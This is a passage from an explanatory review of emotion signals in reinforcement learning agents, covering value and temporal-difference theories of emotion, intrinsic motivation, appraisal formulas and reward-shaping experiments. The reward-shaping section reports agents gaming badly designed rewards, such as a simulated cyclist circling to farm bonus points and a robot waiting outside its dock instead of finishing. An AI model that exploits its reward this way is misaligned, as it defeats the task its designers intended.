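# Emotion in reinforcement learning agents: computational models and intrinsic motivation

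## Rewards, values and theories of emotion

Researchers who study emotion in reinforcement learning agents ask which part of such an agent, if any, serves the function that emotion serves in people. Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to maximize the total numerical reward it receives over time. Psychologists credit human emotion with roughly two functions. It pushes a person towards some kind of action, as fear pushes towards flight, and it gives feedback on how things went, which shapes later behaviour. An agent also has to choose actions and learn from feedback, which is a reason to look for a counterpart to emotion in it. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, found 52 papers that combine the two subjects.

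Researchers have related emotion to different parts of reinforcement learning. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever proposed the value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come. *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) instead proposes the error by which an agent corrects that estimate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025), describes emotion in terms of rewards, which an animal will work to get, and punishers, which it will work to avoid.

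*Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits* (2025), a review of research on personality and emotion, lists five components of an emotional episode: an evaluation of the situation, a subjective feeling, a tendency to act, a change in the body and an outward expression. The computational models concern what emotion does and leave open whether an agent has subjective feelings. An "emotion signal" is therefore any quantity in an agent that its designers identify with an emotion, whether or not the agent feels it.

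### The parts of a learning agent

Suppose a robot has to find its way through an office building to a charging dock. At every step the robot is in a state, which is the information it has about its situation, such as its position and battery level. It takes an action, such as rolling forward or turning left. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and the rule may be probabilistic. After each action the robot receives a reward, which is a single number. The designer might set the reward to 10 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else.

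A robot that went by the next reward alone would have no reason to prefer one corridor to another, because every step before the last one pays 0. It has to take later rewards into account, and the discount factor, written γ and usually a little below 1, fixes how heavily they count. The quantity to maximise is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 if it comes one step later still.

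The value function, V, gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state onward if it keeps to its policy. Many algorithms instead store a value for each action in each state, but the idea is the same. A state's value can differ greatly from its immediate reward. A robot one step from the dock has received no reward, yet its state has a value of 10. A state can also give a large immediate reward but lead to no further reward.

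Nobody hands the robot the correct values, so it has to learn them, and the standard way is to compare its estimate before a step with what the step turned up. The gap is the temporal-difference error, written δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that came with the step, V(now) is the estimate for the state the robot was in, and V(next) is the estimate for the state it has reached. Say the robot turns a corner and finds itself in a corridor that has led to the dock before. There is no reward for turning corners, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9, V(next) = 8 and V(now) = 5,

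δ = 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2.

The robot's estimate of future reward is now higher than it was a moment earlier, even though no reward has arrived. It can learn from that difference without waiting to see whether it reaches the dock.

The robot learns by moving V(now) some fraction of the way towards the better estimate, 7.2. If the fraction is one half, V(now) rises from 5 to 6.1. If the robot passes the same corner again and V(next) is still 8, δ will be 1.1. On the next pass it will be 0.55, and it will keep shrinking towards zero as V(now) approaches 7.2. The corner is still as good a place to be, but its value is no longer unexpected.

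If joy is high value, a robot that has learned its way around has steady joy at the corner, but if joy is positive δ, its joy there fades with repetition and returns only when something changes. Broekens takes the second position, treating joy and distress as positive and negative δ, and fear as a negative δ that the agent computes while imagining what might happen next. In Broekens's example, a six-year-old boy on a family outing climbs rocks without fear, while his mother is afraid when she holds him firmly at the edge of a ravine, although the climbing is objectively more dangerous. She imagines the fall, and the imagined loss produces a sharp drop in value. The boy has no such drop because he does not look ahead.

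On this account an agent can feel fear only if it has a model, meaning some way of predicting what its actions or other events will lead to. Broekens also accepts that if the agent's estimates already fully account for a bad outcome, imagining it produces no adjustment and therefore no fear. This is a bold claim, because people who have known about an operation for weeks often seem to go on dreading it. To explain such cases, the theory would have to hold that their estimates still don't fully account for the operation.

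### Where reward comes from

So far, the designer has set the agent's rewards. An animal has no designer, so anyone comparing agents with animals has to ask what determines the animal's rewards.

Primary rewards are built into the agent. In animals, they work through processes that evolution hard-wired because they affected survival and reproduction. Value comes from learning what predicts reward. For a dog, the taste of a biscuit is a primary reward. The rustle of the packet is at first only a noise, but it becomes attractive because biscuits follow, and it stops being attractive if they no longer follow for long enough. Psychologists call the rustle a secondary reward, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, identify the value function as the basis of secondary reward.

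Rewards also differ in what they are for. Extrinsic reward is for a task outcome or an external resource, such as food or the dock, while intrinsic reward is for some feature of the agent's own experience or knowledge, such as the novelty of what it has just seen. Moerland and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the reward could occur in any world. An agent can never receive a reward for food in a world without food, but it can receive a reward for novelty in any world because it computes that reward from its own history and its model of how things work.

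It is tempting to merge the two distinctions, and to suppose that food and the like are primary while curiosity is something animals pick up because exploring has led them to food. The psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, very influential in its day, implied as much: all behaviour served bodily needs, either directly or through learned association. Singh, Lewis and colleagues go through the evidence that turned most psychologists against it:

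- Hungry rats will, under certain conditions, explore an unfamiliar space in preference to eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new one.
- Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.
- Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to learn that exploring pays.
- The chance to explore keeps its pull without any pairing with food, whereas a learned reward such as the rustling packet fades without it.

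The last two points are the strongest evidence because they are hard to explain as the result of learned association. Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude that intrinsic reward is primary. An agent can have a built-in reward for novelty, just as it can for food, and then learn the value of things that predict novelty, such as the door to a room it has never entered.

In textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning, the agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back states and rewards. The rewards come from a "critic", a component of the environment that scores the agent's behaviour. Placing the critic in the environment is harmless for backgammon, where it is a line of code that returns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but misleading for an animal, because nothing in its physical surroundings emits rewards.

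Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper with the same main title, redrew the diagram. They split the environment into an external part, which is the world, and an internal part, which lies inside the animal's skin and contains the critic. The internal environment and the agent together make up what they label the "organism". The loop then runs as follows:

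1. The external environment sends sensations to the organism.
2. The internal environment turns these into a state, and the critic, which also monitors the body's condition, issues a reward.
3. The agent, which is now only the part that learns and decides, receives both and makes a decision.
4. The internal environment, through the muscles for example, turns the decision into an action on the world.

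In the textbook diagram, a pat on the head is a reward, but in the redrawn one it is a stimulus that the critic converts into an appropriate amount of primary reward. Food is also a stimulus, and the same food produces more reward when an animal is hungry than when it is full.

The change leaves the mathematics as it was, because the learning algorithm never depended on where its rewards came from, but it clears up two confusions. First, every reward in the redrawn diagram comes from inside, including the reward for food, so "intrinsic" cannot mean "coming from inside". Second, the critic that issues reward is separate from the value function, which engineers often call an "adaptive critic". The first is part of the internal environment and determines what counts as good, while the second is part of the agent and learns to predict it, so a claim that emotion resembles "the critic" could mean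 either.

The internal environment is the interesting addition for emotion research because it can evaluate an event in light of the organism's needs before the learner receives a numerical reward. Singh, Barto and Chentanez also wanted it to hold a motivational system that would work for many problems, so that engineers would not have to handcraft a new reward for each.

### Three psychological accounts of emotion

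Theories of emotion differ on what that evaluation should consist of, and the designers of these agents have borrowed from three schools of psychology.

According to the first, there is a small set of basic emotions, each with its own pattern of response. Fear, for example, comes with a tendency to avoid, a negative feeling and a typical expression. Paul Ekman's work on facial expressions that people recognise across cultures suggested anger, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and disgust as the basic emotions. Such a list is convenient for an engineer, who can give the agent six variables and six behaviours. But psychologists do not agree on the list, and Moerland and colleagues report proposals with 2 to 18 entries.

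Dimensional theorists instead place emotions in a continuous space, usually with axes for valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). *The Confrustion Constellation* (2025), a paper on confusion and frustration, describes the best-known version, the circumplex model, as a circle with four quadrants: happy (pleasant, high arousal), anxious (unpleasant, high arousal), sad (unpleasant, low arousal) and content (pleasant, low arousal). Valence seems easy to connect to an agent, since value and δ can both be high or low. But two axes are too few for some purposes. Anger lies close to disgust, and also to fear, since anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal. Some theorists add a third axis, dominance.

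Appraisal theorists hold that an emotion results from a person's evaluation of what an event means for them, so the same event can produce different emotions in different people. The most detailed version is Klaus Scherer's component process model. *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task* (Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer, 2015) sets it out as a sequence of checks. The person first assesses whether the event is new, whether it is pleasant, whether it matters to them and they understand it, and whether it helps or hinders their goals. They then assess who or what caused it, whether anyone can control the consequences, whether they have the power to do so themselves, and whether it violates a norm. The order is logical, since there is little point in a person working out what they can do about an event before knowing whether it hinders their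 goals.

Suppose a walker finds a large dog standing on the only path home. The dog is unexpected and unwelcome, and it blocks a goal. These appraisals are the same for anger and fear, but the checks on control and power distinguish them. Control is whether human action could change the situation at all, and power is whether this person has the means to change it. Somebody could move the dog, so control is high. If the walker knows how to handle dogs and has a lead, power is also high and the model predicts anger, particularly if there is a careless owner to blame. If the walker has no means of moving the dog, power is low and the model predicts fear. If a landslide had carried off the path and nobody could do anything about it, control and power would both be low, which is the pattern for sadness.

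If the charging robot finds its corridor blocked, and the detour takes it from a state worth 8 to one worth 5 with no reward on the step, then δ = 0 + 4.5 − 8 = −3.5. This measures how much worse things got. It is the same whether or not the robot could push the obstacle aside, provided the resulting estimates are the same, so δ cannot by itself distinguish the angry walker from the frightened one. Broekens's theory separates fear from distress by whether the loss is imagined or actual. That test can disagree with one based on power, because a walker who pictures the dog on tomorrow's route, and is confident of dealing with it, might have both a negative δ in imagination and high power.

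Rolls thinks appraisal theorists are describing reward in vaguer terms. To appraise an event, in his view, is presumably to assess whether it is a reward or a punisher, and the language of rewards is more precise. This seems right for the check on goals. It fits the check on power less well, because classing an event as a punisher doesn't establish whether one can cope with it, and the difference between the two walkers depends on whether they can cope.

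Experimental support for these later checks is partial. Gentsch and colleagues recorded facial muscle activity while people gambled, and varied the feedback so that it signalled a win, a loss or a break-even result together with high or low power. In a second experiment they also varied control. Winning or losing affected the face from about 600 milliseconds after the feedback, and power, the check that separates anger from fear, affected it from about 800, which is the predicted order. The main effects of control, which separates fear from sadness, were inconclusive. Facial muscle responses to a gambling result are also quite different from feeling anger, fear or sadness.

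Appraisal theory also describes which evaluations go with which emotion but, as Moerland and colleagues note, explains little about where those evaluations come from. This gap matters more to engineers than to psychologists, because a person can judge whether they have the power to change a situation without knowing how they reached the answer, whereas an agent needs someone to specify the calculation.

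## Theory: where emotion signals come from and what they change

Many designers have tried to specify how an agent could calculate its appraisals. Moerland and colleagues surveyed these attempts and other models of emotion in learning agents. They searched Google Scholar for papers that mention emotion together with "reinforcement learning" and "computational", or with "Markov decision process", the formal name for a task defined by states, actions and rewards. They scanned the abstracts, then went through papers that cited a few core works, and ended up with 52 papers. They mostly left out systems that detect a user's emotions, because they were interested in the agent's own.

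"Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots: A Survey" classifies papers by what the agent computes its emotion signal from and what the signal then changes. In these papers, the signal comes from bodily needs, appraisals, values and rewards, or hard-wired links from the sensors. It can change the agent's reward, state, learning parameters or choice of action, or it can change nothing inside the agent and only show people how the agent is doing.

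### Bodily needs

A robot's battery level is a homeostatic variable, an internal quantity that the agent must keep near a set point. Its distance from the set point is the drive, which for energy amounts to hunger. With several variables, the total drive is a weighted sum:

D = θ₁|h₁* − h₁| + θ₂|h₂* − h₂| + …

where h is the current level of a variable, h* is its set point and θ is its importance. The reward for an event is the amount by which the event reduces the drive:

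reward = D(before) − D(after)

This puts Hull's drive theory into numbers, and the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines reward in the same way. Suppose energy has a set point of 10 and a weight of 1, and a meal adds 5. An animal at 4 goes to 9, so its drive falls from 6 to 1 and the meal is worth 5. An animal already at 10 goes to 15, its drive rises from 0 to 5, and the same meal is worth −5. (If the body can't store the surplus, the meal is worth 0.)

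With water as a second variable, the agent can switch between goals without an explicit rule for switching. At energy 9 and water 3, with equal weights and set points of 10, a drink can reduce the drive by far more than a meal can. But the agent's state has to include these internal levels. Otherwise the same meal gives a reward of 5 one day and −5 the next, and the agent cannot learn why.

Such an agent has no reason to starve itself for the reward of eating, because it loses as much reward by becoming hungry as it gains from the later meal, and discounting makes the later meal count for less. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) summarises the general result, proved by Keramati and Gutkin, that maximising the discounted sum of these rewards is equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of drives.

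Designers have derived emotions from drives in two ways. Gadanho and Hallam, who built one of the first such systems in 1998, gave each emotion its own variables. Sadness came from low energy, fear from collisions, and anger from restlessness, which rose when the robot made no progress. Salichs and Malfaz (2012) instead combined all the variables into one measure of well-being, a constant minus the total drive. They called a rise in well-being happiness and a fall unhappiness, so happiness at a meal is the same quantity as the reward for the meal.

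### Appraisals as formulas

An appraisal variable, as Moerland and colleagues define it, is a close relative of intrinsic reward, because it too depends on the agent's history and world model. Two of the simpler formulas are:

relevance = 1 / (1 + estimated steps to the goal)

recency = 1 − 1 / (steps since the last visit to this state)

For the charging robot, relevance is 0.2 four steps from the dock, 0.5 one step away and 1 at the dock. Despite its name, recency rises with the time since the robot last saw a place, from 0.5 after two steps to 0.99 after a hundred. Other designers measure uncertainty by training several models of the world and comparing how much their predictions differ. Curiosity can also be measured by how much a new observation changes the agent's model.

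Control is harder to define. In one of the surveyed agents, it is high in situations the agent has often visited, in another when the agent has succeeded more often than it has failed, and in a third when there are no obstacles. In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens compares two more formulas and calls them equally plausible. One uses the difference in value between the current situation and the next to measure how completely the agent has learned its world. The other uses the difference in value between the best and worst next situations to measure the agent's freedom of choice.

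These definitions can give opposite results. Suppose the robot is in a familiar corridor so narrow that it can only go forward. It has high control if the formula counts past visits, but none if the formula measures freedom of choice. In Scherer's model, control and power distinguish anger, fear and sadness, so the designer's choice of formula could determine which emotion the robot has in that corridor. Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen, who later tested a model of appraisal on people, also had to choose a formula for power.

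Some designers skip the calculation and wire a sensor straight to an emotion. In a robot by Tsankova (2002), the collision detector produces frustration. Other robots adjust their own emotion to the one they detect in a person's face or voice. Moerland and colleagues consider hard-wiring the least useful source, because the designer has to craft each link for the task and learns little about how emotions arise.

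### Values, errors and imagined futures

In 1982 Bozinovski equated emotion with the value of an action. Moerland and colleagues credit this work as a precursor of Q-learning, now a standard method for learning action values. Sutskever made the same comparison in 2025, more than forty years later.

Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, used both the value and the error. They define joy, or distress when the result is negative, as

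joy = (r + V(next) − V(now)) × (1 − P)

where P is the probability that the action leads to that next state. The first bracket is δ without the discount factor, and the second makes unexpected events count for more. If the robot moves from a state worth 5 to one worth 8 with no reward on the way, its joy is 0.3 if the move had a 90% chance of turning out that way and 2.7 if it had a 10% chance. Hope is simply a positive V, and fear is a negative one.

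They ran an agent in a maze and compared its signals with findings on people and animals. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, much as infants show distress and pleasure in their first months but fear only at seven or eight months. Joy faded when the same reward kept coming, and fear faded over time. Making the outcomes of actions more random strengthened joy and distress. They could not confirm that lowering an agent's expectations weakens its hope and strengthens its joy or distress.

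Some of these matches are weak evidence because they follow from the definitions. Values that start at zero can change only when δ is not zero, so hope and fear have to come after joy and distress. Joy also has to fade, as δ did at the charging robot's corner. The prediction about lowered expectations, the one they could not confirm, looks like a harder test.

Treating V as hope and fear also has the problem that V is an average. Suppose a door leads with equal probability to a reward of 10 or a loss of 10. The value of standing in front of it is 0, so the agent has neither hope nor fear, where a person might well have both. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), therefore had the agent simulate many possible futures with its model of the world. For each state it might reach, the agent computes

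probability of getting there × (discounted reward on the way + discounted value there − value now)

The agent's hope is the largest positive result, and its fear is the most negative. At the door, ignoring discounting, hope is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and fear is −5. The agent can also report which future event the fear comes from. Broekens and Jonker had also worked on the 2014 definition, and Broekens's 2018 theory keeps the newer definition.

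In one test the agent drove a taxi, and 30% of its attempts to drop off the passenger failed at random. It completed its first delivery around step 400 but showed no hope on its next trips, because every drop-off so far had worked and success looked certain. After a drop-off failed around step 500, hope rose each time the taxi neared its destination.

In another test, the agent walked near a cliff beside a slippery path. An agent that usually took the best action but sometimes moved at random had a steep rise in fear at the edge, where one random step could send it over. An agent whose chance of choosing an action rose smoothly with the action's estimated value almost never stepped off. It had more fear further away, because it still considered walking on the slippery path. When the agent simulated too few futures, or futures that were too short, it sometimes failed to detect the cliff from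 three or four steps away. Fear in this model therefore depends on how the agent chooses actions and simulates futures, as well as on the danger.

There is also a mathematical reason to prefer δ to V. Suppose a designer subtracts 1 from every reward in a task that never ends. Every course of action loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. With γ = 0.9, however, every value falls by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At the corner from the earlier example, V(now) goes from 5 to −5 and V(next) from 8 to −2. If V is hope and fear, the robot's hope has become fear although it has no reason to act differently. Its error is unchanged:

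δ = −1 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−5) = 2.2

Once the agent has relearned its values, adding c to every reward changes every value by c/(1 − γ), and the changes cancel in the temporal-difference error δ. Immediately after the rewards change, before any relearning, δ shifts by c at every step, so it is lower by 1 if c = −1.

### What the signal changes

Some designers make the emotion part of the agent's state. When the social robot Maggie becomes afraid, fear replaces its strongest drive in the state, and the robot learns separate action values for when it is afraid.

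Others let emotion set the learning parameters. These include the discount factor γ, the learning rate α (the fraction by which an estimate moves towards its target) and the randomness of the agent's choices. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed in the early 2000s that particular neurotransmitters control these quantities in the brain. Doya's proposal inspired Shi and colleagues (2012) and Von Haugwitz and colleagues (2012) to link the same quantities to emotions:

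| Quantity | Doya | Shi and colleagues | Von Haugwitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error δ | dopamine | joy | happiness |
| Discount factor γ | serotonin | relief | fear |
| Randomness of choice | noradrenaline | anger | anger |
| Learning rate α | acetylcholine | fear | surprise |

The two groups agree on anger and roughly on joy, but they model fear differently. Von Haugwitz and colleagues set γ to 1 minus fear, so fear makes the agent short-sighted, which is plausible for an animal in danger. A reward of 10 discounted over three steps counts as 7.3 when fear is 0.1, but 1.25 when fear is 0.5. They also set the learning rate to 1 minus surprise, so the agent learns less from more surprising events, which seems backwards.

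Williams and colleagues (2015) avoided such choices by training the connections and naming the units afterwards. One unit in their navigation system responded to progress and control and made the robot drive faster, so they called it "happy". Another responded to pain and novelty and made the robot drive more slowly, so they called it "fear". Moerland and colleagues recommend this approach. The connections do come from what helps the robot, but because the units were named after training, their names were not predictions that the results could have contradicted.

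Emotion can also act directly on the choice of action. In some agents, valence sets how much the agent explores. In others, frustration makes the agent, such as a stuck robot, switch to another behaviour. Broekens points out that fear makes animals flee or wait at once. Waiting gives an animal time to take in information, but it is useless in a simulated world where nothing happens until the agent moves.

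The remaining use of emotion is display, where the emotion has no effect on learning or behaviour. Moerland and colleagues put the models by Bozinovski and by Jacobs and colleagues in this category, together with their own model of hope and fear. However, when emotion is defined as value or δ, that quantity already drives the agent's learning, and only the emotional label has no effect.

The wider study of emotional agents gives more attention to displaying emotion. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026; first published November 2025) surveys 298 studies, including work on users' emotions, which Moerland and colleagues had left out. It classes 32% of the studies as work on recognising emotion, 30% as work on expressing it in text, speech or faces, and 25% as work on how emotions arise in an agent and affect its thinking. The remaining 13% are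 general or foundational. The survey still lists calculating appraisal variables as one of the open problems.

### Rival definitions of fear

Suppose the charging robot once fell down a staircase. It now stands at the top again, undamaged, on a familiar route a few steps from the dock, with a small chance of slipping. Whether it is afraid depends on whose definition it uses:

| Designers | What fear is | Is the robot afraid? |
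|---|---|---|
| Gadanho and Hallam | Pain from collisions | No, it has hit nothing |
| Williams and colleagues | Pain together with novelty | No, it is unhurt and knows the place |
| Shi and colleagues | Growing punishment | No, it is receiving none |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Negative state value | No, if the nearby dock keeps the value positive |
| Salichs and Malfaz | The worst value ever recorded for an action in this state | Yes, however long ago it fell |
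| Moerland and colleagues | A loss foreseen in simulation | Yes, if it looks far enough ahead |

Yu and colleagues (2015) study groups of agents and define an agent as afraid when it cheats while the others cooperate, so their definition does not apply to a lone robot.

Some of these definitions measure present injury, one measures memory and others measure prospects. Broekens would rule out pain altogether, arguing that it is a hard-wired sensation with a fixed meaning, while an emotion evaluates a change in one's situation. Moerland and colleagues found no case of one group reproducing another's test scenario, so designers have had little pressure to choose between the definitions.

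### Emotion as extra reward

Many designers add the emotion signal to the task reward, so that the agent seeks positive emotions as well as success. Moerland and colleagues call all such additions "reward shaping", whether they only help the agent learn its task or in effect give it a different one.

Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the difference with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining a point each time. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting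 point.

Ng, Harada and Russell identified the safe bonuses in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every state a number Φ, its potential, and add to each step's reward

γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Whatever numbers the designer chooses, the best policy stays the same. The reason is that the bonuses, added up with discounting, cancel in pairs:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

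Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot change where it started. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, and their ranking does not change. (In an undiscounted task that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) With such a bonus, the agent riding the bicycle loses as much for a step away from the goal as it gained for the step towards it.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer knows certain things about how actions lead to new states.

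Rewarding relevance can make an agent avoid finishing its task. Suppose the charging robot receives its relevance as a bonus at every step, with γ = 0.99. If it waits one step from the dock, it collects 0.5 per step forever, a discounted total of 50. If it docks, it collects 10 plus a final bonus of 1 and the task ends, so the best policy is now to wait outside the dock.

Drive reduction comes out better. If Φ is minus the drive, the reward for a meal splits into two parts:

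D(before) − D(after) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(now)] − (1 − γ)D(after)

The part in square brackets has the safe form. The rest is a penalty at every step for whatever drive remains, and only this penalty can change which policy is best. The burst of reward at a meal can help the agent learn, but eating is worthwhile over a lifetime because the agent spends less time hungry.

The theorem also strengthens the case for δ over V. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives the safe bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with each value higher by Φ. Given the same experiences, the two have the same δ at every step, and under almost all the usual policies they choose actions with the same probabilities. Their values still differ by Φ. If V were hope and fear, one learner could be hopeful and the other fearful throughout,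 even though both behaved the same way. A defender of V could answer that evolution fixed animals' rewards, so the zero point is less arbitrary in animals than in robots. That may be right, but they would then have to specify where the zero lies.

A designer may want an emotional reward to change the best policy so that the agent does something new. Experiments such as those on Sequeira's agents are needed to show whether the change helps.

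Liu, Tan and colleagues, in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (August 2026), treat an emotion as a set of weights that determines how much each of several competing goals matters in the current state. They first trained a controller to act well under any weighting of energy and achievement, then froze it. A second network learned which weights to choose in each state, and its only reward was 1 for every step the agent survived.

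The agent's world was a 3 × 3 grid with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. Every action used energy, batteries restored it, and fruit counted only as achievement. The network learned to prioritize energy while batteries remained and fruit later. In 93% of the states where it gave achievement full priority, no battery was left. The agent survived 14.97 steps on average, compared with 12.88 for the best fixed weighting and 14.53 for a handwritten rule that put energy first until the batteries ran out. An agent trained directly to survive lasted 16.00 steps.

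Some agents in the 2017 survey already used emotions to change the weights of different value functions. Liu and colleagues add a way to learn the weights from a higher goal. Their emotional agent only slightly outperformed the handwritten rule, however, and the directly trained agent did better at survival, the only thing the network was rewarded for. The emotional agent collected far more fruit (1.37 pieces against 0.09), but fruit did not help it survive. Liu and colleagues attribute the shortfall in survival to the frozen controller, which limits the network to behaviours the controller has already learned.

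## Simulation experiments: curiosity and appraisal as rewards

An agent whose only reward comes at the end of a long task has to reach the end by luck before it can learn anything. An intrinsic reward gives it something to learn from before then. In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested using such a reward as an artificial form of curiosity, and researchers have since tested the idea mostly in small simulated worlds.

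### The playroom

In 2004, Singh, Barto and Chentanez put an agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey, a block that turns music on and a block that turns it off. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker. When its eye and hand are on the same object, it can use that object. For example, it can kick the ball, which rolls towards the marker. The monkey cries out only if the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings.

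Getting the monkey to cry takes 14 steps. The agent has to turn on the light to tell the blocks apart, then find the blue block and press it to start the music. It then has to turn the light back off, find the bell and put the marker there, and find the ball and kick it.

The agent builds up to this with reusable skills called options. An option consists of a policy, the set of states in which the agent can start following it, and a condition for stopping. Because it follows a policy rather than a fixed list of moves, the option for turning on the light works wherever the eye and hand are. An option can also use other options as single actions. For each option, the agent learns a model that predicts where it will lead.

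Singh, Barto and Chentanez built the agent to treat changes in light and sound as salient. The first time a salient event happens, the agent creates an option for bringing it about. Every time it happens, the agent receives

intrinsic reward = τ[1 − P(event)]

where P(event) is the probability that the option's model gave to the event and τ is a constant. With τ = 10, an event that the model gave no chance is worth 10, an event with an 80% chance is worth 2, and an event with a 98% chance is worth 0.2.

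Suppose the agent turns on the light by accident. The reward raises the value of the actions that led to it, so the agent repeats them. With practice it gets better at turning on the light and at predicting the result, so the reward shrinks and the agent gets "bored" and moves on. If the light later comes on in an unfamiliar state, the reward returns. In the experiment the agent mastered the light first and the monkey last, and it learned the harder skills fairly quickly once it had learned the easier ones.

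The agent keeps a skill after getting bored with it, because the intrinsic reward affects only what the agent chooses to do. Each option learns separately, from whether it reaches its event. The agent therefore kept using the light switch as a step toward other goals long after the light had stopped being interesting.

This reward, 1 − P(event), fades with repetition, as the temporal-difference error δ does, but it measures the error in predicting events rather than reward. The idea came from dopamine neurons, which respond to a striking new stimulus much as they do to an unexpected reward, but less as the stimulus becomes familiar.

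To test whether the intrinsic reward helped, Singh, Barto and Chentanez gave two agents an extrinsic reward whenever the monkey cried out, and gave one of them the intrinsic reward as well. Averaged over 100 runs, the agent with both rewards took clearly fewer steps between cries, although the paper shows this only as a curve and doesn't give the size of the difference.

The agent had some help from its designers, because the kinds of event they made salient (light, music and the bell) are the ones the monkey task depends on. An agent built to find the positions of the blocks interesting might have spent its time pushing them around. Singh, Barto and Chentanez acknowledge that rewarding unexpected salient events is one of the simplest possibilities and can't explain much of what makes exploration interesting.

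### Evolving a reward function

In animals, evolution determined which events are rewarding. Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated this with two nested searches. The outer search looks for a good reward function, and the inner search is the learning that an agent does within one life:

1. Choose a candidate reward function.
2. Put an agent with that reward function in a randomly chosen environment and let it learn for a whole life.
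3. Score the life by its fitness, an outside measure that the agent does not learn from.
4. Repeat this in many environments, take the average, and keep the candidate with the highest average fitness.

One candidate reward function rewards the agent for whatever raises its fitness. Because this function is one of the candidates, the best candidate's average fitness must be at least as high as this function's. The experiments test whether another reward function does better.

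The main experiment used a 6 × 6 grid of four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened a box, it could eat only on the next step, after which the food escaped. The open box then had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal added 1 to fitness and left the agent full for one step; otherwise it was hungry. In the harder version, a life lasted 20,000 steps and there was no food for the first 10,000.

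Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions and averaged fitness over 200 sampled environments. In the harder version, the best function gave 0.5 for being full with both boxes open and 0.3 for being full with one open. Hunger brought a negative reward, but a less negative one at the moment a box was opening. Opening a box therefore never earned a hungry agent a positive reward, but it was the least bad option available.

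That was enough to make the agent "play" with the boxes during the half of its life without food. By the time food appeared, it had learned to reach and open both boxes, and only had to learn to eat. An agent that gets 1 for a meal and 0 for everything else receives 0 for those 10,000 steps whatever it does, so its reward doesn't encourage it to learn where the boxes are.

The best function that rewarded only eating still did worse than the one that favoured opening boxes, but it did much better than this simple version because it gave hunger a negative reward. The agent's value estimates started near zero, so every action it tried turned out worse than estimated, and it moved on to untried actions. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but here it changed how well the agent explored.

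The winning agent ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, because an open box took ten steps on average to close and the walk between boxes was usually shorter. The agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

In a second experiment, a worm sat at the end of one of three corridors. The agent could see the worm only when it was on the same square, and after each meal a new worm appeared in a different corridor. An agent rewarded only for eating got stuck in most runs because its model kept predicting worms where it had found them before. An agent that moved at random did much better. The best reward function put a large weight on recency (the time since the agent had last taken the same action in the same place) and a smaller weight on eating. With it, the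 agent ate several orders of magnitude more worms than when it was rewarded for eating alone.

The best policy for an agent with such a faulty model was to stay stuck. The bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe could not have changed that, because they leave the best policy unchanged. Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic reward is to make up for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or poor perception. They also conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness.

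I see no reason to doubt the main result within these worlds, but two boxes can be placed in four corners in only six ways, so the search effectively covered every environment the agent could meet. The search also took a lot of computation, since testing 54,000 functions in 200 environments meant simulating 10.8 million lives.

### Appraisals as rewards

In 2011, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva used the same approach to test appraisal theory. They added a weighted sum of four appraisals to the extrinsic reward of an agent that foraged in a simulated world:

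- Novelty falls as the agent visits a state more often.
- Control rises with the number of visits.
- Relevance rises as the agent gets nearer to its goal.
- Valence is the ratio of the current reward to the agent's value estimate.

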